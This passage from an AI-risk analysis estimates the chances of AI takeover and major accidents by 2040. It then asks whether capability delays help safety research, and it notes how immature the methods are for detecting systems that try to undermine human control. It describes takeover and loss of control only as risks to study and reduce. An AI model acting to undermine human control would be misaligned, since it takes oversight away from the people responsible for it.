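| Major accident by 2040 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| At least one of the two | 11.8% | 10.8% | 11.7% |

The last row is calculated as if takeovers and accidents were independent. In the middle column, the higher chance of accidents offsets about half of the two-point fall in the chance of takeover. In the last column, a small loss of confidence in safety training removes nearly all of the remaining benefit. If the chance that a capable system takes over rose from 25% to 31.25%, the overall chance of takeover would be the same as before, despite the delay.

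Counting events gives a thousand deaths the same weight as the loss of human control, which few people would accept. If a takeover is a thousand times worse than a major accident, accidents hardly affect the total, and expected harm falls by about 20% in the middle column and 10% in the last. The effect on safety training therefore matters much more than the effect on accidents to someone mainly worried about takeover, though someone responsible for a hospital would weigh the two differently.

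### When a delay would make AI safer

The best argument for welcoming brittleness is that the delay it causes leaves more time for safety work. Suppose safety research halves the chance of takeover by a capable system every five years. A nine-month delay, the effect of a routine result in the earlier timeline calculation, would lower that chance from 25% to 22.5%, and a delay of three and three-quarter years, the effect of a demanding result, would lower it to about 15%. That reduction could easily outweigh the extra accidents.

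For this to happen, safety research has to keep advancing while abilities stall, and its results have to apply to the systems that eventually become dangerous. Work on language models might help little if, as Steven Byrnes expects, AGI comes from a different paradigm. Companies also have to use the extra time for safety. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026, so companies can do this when they have a strong enough reason. But Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown.

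Researchers also need a way to tell whether the extra time is making AI safer. Cotra thinks the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is still at an early stage, and that there are no settled methods for determining whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Improving these measurements would be a good use of a delay, and researchers can work on them with existing models.

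A delay would help less if safety research depends heavily on AI. Models too unreliable to automate research on new abilities may also be too unreliable to automate safety research, which would slow both. The delay would help most with work that people can do themselves, such as securing computer systems, building better monitoring and writing rules for how companies use models.
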